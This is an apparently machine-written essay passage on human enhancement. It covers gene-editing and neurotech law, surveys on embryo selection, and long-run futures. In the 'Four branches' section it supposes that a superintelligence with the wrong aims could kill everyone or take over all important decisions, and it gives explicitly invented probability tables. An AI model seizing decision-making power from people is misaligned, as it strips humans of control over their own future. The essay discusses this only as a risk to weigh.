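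China made heritable gene editing a crime in 2021, after the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies and went to prison for it. Heritable editing is illegal in some 70 countries, according to Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023). A national ban is hard to enforce against people who travel. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, achieved the first birth after a procedure that replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria. American rules did not allow the procedure, so he used a clinic in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". A government could punish the doctor or the parents afterwards, but it could hardly refuse the baby entry.

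Laws on brain implants mostly cover safety and data, and rarely address enhancement. In the United States, once the regulator has approved a device for patients, doctors may generally use it for other purposes, so a healthy person might only need to find a willing surgeon. Several states, including California and Colorado, protect data from the brain. Chile went further in 2021 and protected brain activity in its constitution. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

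In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. The recommendation is not binding, but it calls for affordable access and strong protection of mental privacy. It also advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity.

China is also trying to build a brain-computer interface (BCI) industry. In 2025 seven government bodies published a plan that calls for major technical advances in BCIs by 2027 and two or three world-leading companies by 2030. Hubei province set a price of 6,552 yuan, about $900, for the operation to insert an implant. The national plan mainly concerns medicine, but it also encourages wearable devices that would track the alertness of workers in dangerous industries such as mining and nuclear power. These devices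 might prevent accidents, but managers could also use them to see which workers were daydreaming.

### What people say they would choose

British and Chinese rules both depend on separating medical reasons from other reasons, but people don't seem to observe that distinction when they have to choose an embryo. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes an experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They recruited 1,467 Americans, using quotas to match the national population. They asked 735 of them which of four attributes they would test embryos for. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and picked one from each pair. The last column shows how much less often people picked an embryo with an above-average risk than one with an average risk.

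| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 percentage points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 percentage points |

People avoided a raised risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a raised risk of heart disease, and much more strongly than poor eyesight, which is a medical condition. A further 623 participants in China showed the same pattern with slightly larger effects. The journal accepted the design before the team collected any data, so the researchers could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. They reported two of their seven hypotheses as unsupported.

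But the embryos were imaginary, and participants didn't have to pay for the information or go through IVF. The descriptions also made every prediction look equally trustworthy, although predictions of behaviour are much weaker within families. The experiment is good evidence that people would use such information if they had it, but weaker evidence that they would pay for it.

Survey results also depend on wording. Awad's team asked about avoiding low IQ and found that 61% of people were open to testing for non-medical traits. In an earlier Harvard Medical School survey, three in four Americans supported screening for disease, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease.

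In January 2022, Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 Americans how likely they would be to use a service that raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. The average likelihood was 43% among people asked about embryo selection, 34% among those asked about gene editing and 69% among those asked about a course to prepare for the college entrance test. The researchers told everyone to assume that the service was safe and free, and that they were already having IVF, so actual demand would be much lower at today's prices.

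Graduates were keener on embryo selection than people without degrees (48% to 40%). If they were also better able to pay, the children who already had the best prospects would gain most. Meyer and colleagues warn that such gains could build up over several generations and be passed on alongside wealth.

### When refusing becomes costly

Advertisers already play on parents' fear of falling behind. In the autumn of 2025, Nucleus put posters in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that once embryo screening is available, responsible parents have to make a decision nobody faced before. Those who decline screening may have to justify that choice to themselves, and perhaps later to the child.

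Meyer and colleagues tested this kind of pressure by telling some survey participants that one in ten parents used embryo selection and others that nine in ten did. The higher figure raised willingness to use it by only 5 percentage points. Seeing classmates overtake their own child would probably affect parents more than reading a number in a survey. Attitudes can also change quickly. Most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born.

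Employers could pressure workers to accept enhancement without ordering them to. American military pilots have taken amphetamines on long missions under a consent form that called the drug voluntary but let a commander ground a pilot who declined it, if the mission seemed to require the drug. If an implant ever made healthy people better at their jobs, companies could offer a similar choice. For now the pressure is to use AI tools, which workers can at least stop using at the end of the day.

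Governments also compete, and one that feared a rival's enhanced scientists might subsidise its own enhancement programme even if most of its citizens disliked the idea. Each country's programme would strengthen the case for the other's. Genetic enhancement may not appeal to politicians who want results before the next election, because its benefits take so long to appear. Implants would produce results sooner if they worked.

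Public provision would narrow the gap between rich and poor families, and it can increase the use of IVF. Israel offers IVF free to anyone who wants it, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In Japan, where national insurance began to cover treatment in 2022, the share of births from assisted reproduction rose from about 2.7% in 2010 to 11.7% in 2023. *IVF and global birth rates* attributes the rise partly to that reform and partly to a collapse in total births. Public support has shrunk in Britain, where the health service's share of IVF cycles fell from 35% in 2019 to 28% in 2024, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* by the regulator, HFEA.

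At the Californian price of $61,000 per success, providing IVF for every American birth would cost about $220 billion a year, nearly a quarter of what the country spends on public schools. The cost might be lower, since fertile couples would need fewer cycles. If every child then gained 7 IQ points, no family would move ahead of another, but about four times as many people would score above 145. Even with free access, the gains would be unequal, because current polygenic scores are less accurate for people of non-European ancestry.

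Free access would also mean that parents could no longer give price, the easiest reason, for declining embryo selection. The hormones and surgery would still put some parents off, and others object to choosing among embryos at all. If selection were free and almost universal, other people might see refusal as neglect. A government could protect parents who refuse by forbidding schools and employers to ask how someone was conceived. American law already stops most employers from asking for genetic information. But employers can still test applicants' abilities, so privacy laws would not prevent them from finding real differences.

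## Which long-run futures become more or less likely

Human enhancement could make extinction less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely. How much it changes either likelihood depends on whether large enhancements arrive before superintelligence and whether people merge with AI or stay separate from it. These two questions give four scenarios, each with several possible outcomes.

### Four branches

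If superintelligence comes first and people stay separate from it, their future depends mostly on alignment. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone, or leave people alive but take over every important decision. An aligned one could develop safe enhancements for anyone who wanted them, which might lead to a society of enhanced and unenhanced people. It could also help its owners enhance themselves and rule indefinitely.

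People who merged with an existing superintelligence would start out much less capable than it. They might survive as parts of larger minds without making any decisions, and whoever controlled the AI part could influence everyone connected to it.

If people are greatly enhanced first and stay separate from AI, much more capable people would decide whether to build superintelligence. They might solve alignment, or keep a ban in place for generations. But they might also build dangerous AI sooner, or use their abilities to dominate everyone else.

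Enhanced people who later chose to merge with AI could set the terms of the merger, including who may alter the AI part. That is safer than merging with a superintelligence that already exists. But a small group that was both enhanced and merged would be extremely hard to remove from power.

### A toy calculation

The probabilities in the next table are invented to show how the parts of the tree interact. Extinction is less likely in the merged branches, on the assumption that Altman's argument is partly right. Lock-in is more likely there, because one controller could influence many minds. The last row is a comparison case in which superintelligence arrives late but no one has been enhanced.

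| Branch | Extinction | Disempowerment | Lock-in by an enhanced group | Varied society | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first, separate | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Superintelligence first, merged | 20% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Enhancement first, separate | 10% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Enhancement first, merged | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Late superintelligence, no enhancement | 20% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 25% |

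Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives late enough for enhanced people to affect it, and a 20% chance of merger whichever comes first. With an enhancement programme, the chance of extinction is

0.9 × (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20%) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%) = 26.1%

The chance is 27.2% without the programme, where the comparison row replaces the two enhancement-first branches. The next table gives the results for every end state, including what happens if a well-enforced halt raises the chance of a late superintelligence from 10% to 60%.

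| End state | 10% chance of enough time, no enhancement | 10%, with enhancement | 60% chance of enough time, no enhancement | 60%, with enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 27.2% | 26.1% | 23.2% | 16.6% |
| Disempowerment | 38.5% | 37.6% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Lock-in by an enhanced group | 12.2% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Varied society | 19.6% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 27.4% |
| Long delay | 2.5% | 2.2% | 15.0% | 13.2% |

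Time is the most important input. If the chance of having enough time is only 10%, even enhanced people who never made a fatal mistake could lower the risk of extinction by at most 2 percentage points. A halt would lower it by 4 points without enhancement and by 10.6 points with it. But more time also gives an enhanced group more opportunity to take over. Under a halt, enhancement more than doubles the chance of lock-in.

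The reduction of 1.1 points when AI comes soon is about the size that *New cause area* guesses for getting strong enhancement ten years earlier, but the numbers here are invented, so the match isn't evidence for the guess. Enhancement might also delay superintelligence. *FAQ*, a question-and-answer page on genetic enhancement, suggests that a visibly fast and well-run programme could weaken the motive to build it. If that raised the chance of having enough time from 10% to 15%, the risk of extinction would fall by almost another point, nearly as much as the enhanced people themselves reduce it in the example. A programme that frightened AI companies into hurrying would have the opposite effect.

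Whether enhancement helps depends on what enhanced people do. The example gives them an average extinction risk of 9%, compared with 20% for ordinary people with the same amount of time. If the true risk for enhanced people were above 20%, enhancement would make extinction more likely, and a longer halt would increase the damage.

### Intelligence without moral concern

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence without raising moral concern makes catastrophe easier to cause. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010) quotes the argument as five claims. It is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Scientific progress gives ever smaller groups the means to kill millions, and smarter people would speed up that progress. Among billions of people, a few will always want to use those means. Nobody will soon be able to make humanity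 moral enough to remove the danger. Until somebody can, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse. Persson and Savulescu conclude that a safe and effective moral enhancement, if anyone develops one, should be compulsory.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of using that power in a given year, a thousand such people create a risk of about 0.1% a year, but a million create a risk of 63%. A moral treatment that halved each person's chance would only reduce the 63% to 39%. Keeping dangerous materials and equipment away from half of these people would work just as well and wouldn't require changing anyone's brain. Powerful AI could increase the number of people with this power much sooner than genetics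 could, by giving ordinary people an expert's abilities.

Harris rejects the first claim, that it is easier to do great harm than great good. He cites Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in December 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare, because nobody can rescue people who aren't already in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They add that one act could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call "Ultimate Harm", while no act could guarantee that such life continues.

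Persson and Savulescu are right that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. But this doesn't show that greater intelligence would increase the danger, because smarter people would also improve defences. Suppose ten attacks are attempted in a century and defenders stop 90% of them, so one succeeds. If enhancement doubles the number of attempts, defenders have to stop 95% to keep successes at one.

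Harris calls cognitive enhancement humanity's best prospect of self-defence. It could speed up work on vaccines against engineered diseases and on ways to deflect asteroids. Harris also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots", whose incompetence could be as disastrous as malice. Greater intelligence might reduce that danger, which a treatment for wickedness would do little to address.

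Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that moral enhancement would need major scientific advances, so slowing science would delay it too. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, make a similar objection. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and ask why people can't pursue both at once. This is reasonable, but the original danger remains if cognitive enhancement arrives decades before moral enhancement, as seems likely.

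Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate enough for anyone to pursue one without the other. Harris gives racial prejudice as an example of the overlap. It usually rests on false beliefs, so education and clearer reasoning can weaken it. But reasoning does less to deter someone who understands exactly how much harm an attack would do and still wants to carry it out.

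A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that intelligence could get ahead of wisdom because psychologists can measure IQ but have no comparable test of wisdom, and collecting enough data to select for wisdom would take far too long. tsvibt replies that people can also become wiser by learning better ideas. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt also argues that abundance gives people more room to care about others, citing centuries of longer lives, less war and more generous welfare. That trend is only mildly reassuring, because people also developed nuclear weapons during those centuries.

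Harris also objects to compulsory moral enhancement because he thinks goodness has no merit if people aren't free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that treated people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, who are no less free than anyone else. That is a fair defence of a treatment that only strengthened altruism and a sense of fairness. But any government that could impose moral enhancement would also decide which traits count as moral, and a dictator might include loyalty among them.

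### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

Effective altruists have discussed brain-computer interfaces as an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a permanent catastrophe for humanity more likely without being one itself. Rafferty (2021) sets out the argument in the *Journal of Futures Studies*. Dictatorships can end through invasion, revolt or a coup. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion, and brain implants could help prevent revolts and coups. Implants that read thoughts could expose even opponents who hide their views perfectly. Implants that stimulate the brain could punish disloyal thoughts with pain or prevent people from feeling anger at the state.

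The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian government would be most secure if it ruled the whole world, because its people would have no freer country to envy. Rafferty thinks implants would make world rule unnecessary. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, but the dictatorships that replaced them would never fall, so eventually no free countries would be left.

This argument depends on control being perfect. Suppose a free country has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 1% chance of becoming free. In the long run, the share of free countries settles at

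recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + collapse rate) = 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67%

If implants cut dictatorships' chance of recovery to zero, no countries would be free in the long run, although 61% of today's free countries would still be free after a century. If dictatorships kept even a 0.1% chance of recovery each year, about a sixth of countries would be free in the long run.

A ruler who used implants to keep guards loyal would still find perfect control difficult to maintain. Somebody has to run the implants, and a technician who can adjust the guards' loyalty can turn them against the ruler. Dictators also die, and their heirs may fight. Software could replace most of the technicians, but the ruler would then depend on the software having the right aims.

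A ruler might not need to implant the whole population. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them. Implanting a few thousand officers and officials could therefore prevent many of the most likely coups.

Today's devices can't do anything like this. A speech implant decodes attempts to talk, after a willing user has helped train it, and it can't search a brain for political opinions. Of the medical uses in *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), adjusting brain stimulation to the patient's needs comes closest to what Rafferty fears. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco reported treating a woman's severe depression with an implant that detected brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with a short burst of current. Finding the right places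 in her brain took days of testing, while she told them how she felt. The device improved her mood, which is much simpler than creating loyalty to a particular person.

Interrogation is a more immediate concern. Rafferty cites a study in which a consumer headset detected that people had seen a face before, even though they couldn't consciously remember it. Such a device would work badly for screening a whole country. If one citizen in a thousand were plotting against the government and the device were right 99% of the time, it would flag about ten loyal people for every plotter. A ruthless government might accept those false accusations, but they would give loyal people a reason to rebel.

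Dictators have easier ways to control people than putting implants in their brains. AI can search messages and recognise faces on a huge scale, and a ruler with reliable robot soldiers would need fewer loyal human ones. Implants would add to this danger mainly by giving rulers access to thoughts that people never express.

Rafferty considers several defences. Export controls would be difficult because implants need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium, and other countries could copy a consumer product. Electromagnetic pulses could disable implants, but also hospitals. Governments could ban non-medical implants, though Rafferty warns that they often abandon such protections in a crisis. A device that is physically unable to stimulate the brain would be safer than one whose maker only promises that it won't, and governments could require this limit before many healthy people have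 implants.

### Competition among minds that can change themselves

A world without a dictator could also lose what people value, if competition decided which minds survived. Bostrom argues this in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which considers minds that can edit and copy themselves. People spend much of their time on music, jokes, friendship and play, and Bostrom suggests that some of these evolved to display qualities that are hard to fake, such as health and intelligence. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, those that gave up music and friendship would have more resources for working and copying themselves.

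In a more extreme version, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules. This could produce a rich, technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. Each step might look sensible to the mind taking it, because minds that refused would fall behind.

The speed of this process depends on how fast minds reproduce. Suppose 1% of minds care only about growth and multiply 5% faster per generation than the rest. For them to become 99% of the population, the ratio between the groups has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

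ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 188

With 25-year generations, biological humans would have about 4,700 years to notice the trend and respond, while software minds that copied themselves every month would have less than 16 years. Merging with AI, or uploading, could therefore make this distant problem urgent.

Bostrom proposes a singleton as the solution, meaning a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, an alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere accepted and enforced. A singleton could limit copying, or it could tax minds that only compete, and subsidise those that live in more valuable ways. In the example, a tax of about 5% of the fast-growing minds' resources each generation would cancel their advantage.

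The rules would have to apply almost everywhere. If one country let these minds grow freely, they could eventually outnumber everyone else, so the singleton would need to inspect computers worldwide for as long as the danger lasted. A body with that much power could become a permanent dictatorship. Limited powers, elections and independent courts would reduce this risk, but these safeguards would have to last a very long time.

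Competition may be less destructive than Bostrom fears, because curiosity, trust and affection can make groups more successful. A group can also shrink as a share of the population and still grow in number, provided other groups leave it enough resources. These are reasons to expect competition to preserve some of what people value, but nobody knows how much.

### What counts as success

People with different values would rank the same end states differently. *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008) describes transhumanists, who want people to be free to transform themselves radically, and bioconservatives, who think people should not substantially change human biology or the human condition. A bioconservative could consider a long delay the best outcome, while a transhumanist could consider a permanent delay a disaster, since the definition of existential risk that Rafferty uses includes a drastic,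 permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that a future in which human minds have changed could be a success. He counts someone as posthuman if their healthy lifespan, thinking or emotional capacity far exceeds what any human could now reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive today. Even someone who doubts that a person would survive such a change could welcome it in their descendants.

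The next table scores each end state from three points of view, with extinction at 0 and the best outcome at 100. The scores are invented. The last column multiplies them by the changes that enhancement makes under a halt in the toy example.

| What matters most | Disempowerment | Lock-in | Varied society | Long delay | Effect of enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced humans must survive and keep their way of life | 20 | 10 | 50 | 100 | +0.4 |
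| Descendants with changed minds count as success | 10 | 20 | 100 | 50 | +5.2 |
| As above, but permanent tyranny is worse than extinction | 10 | −100 | 100 | 50 | −5.6 |

Enhancement offers almost nothing to someone who wants unenhanced humans to survive, because it prevents some extinctions but also creates rivals to them, while it offers much more to someone who would welcome changed descendants. But its value depends most on how bad a person thinks permanent tyranny would be. Two transhumanists who both welcome posthumans could disagree about enhancement for this reason alone.

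Disempowerment is also hard to score because people might live long, comfortable lives under a kind superintelligence without deciding anything important. If the person in the middle row gave that outcome 80 points instead of 10, the benefit of enhancement would fall from 5.2 to 1.4, because people would gain much less by staying in charge.

People who aren't sure which values are right have a reason to prefer futures they can still change. They couldn't change course after extinction or lock-in, but a temporary delay leaves every other option open. A varied society could also keep options open if it protected people who refused enhancement. Those people could see how enhanced lives turned out before choosing one for themselves or their children.
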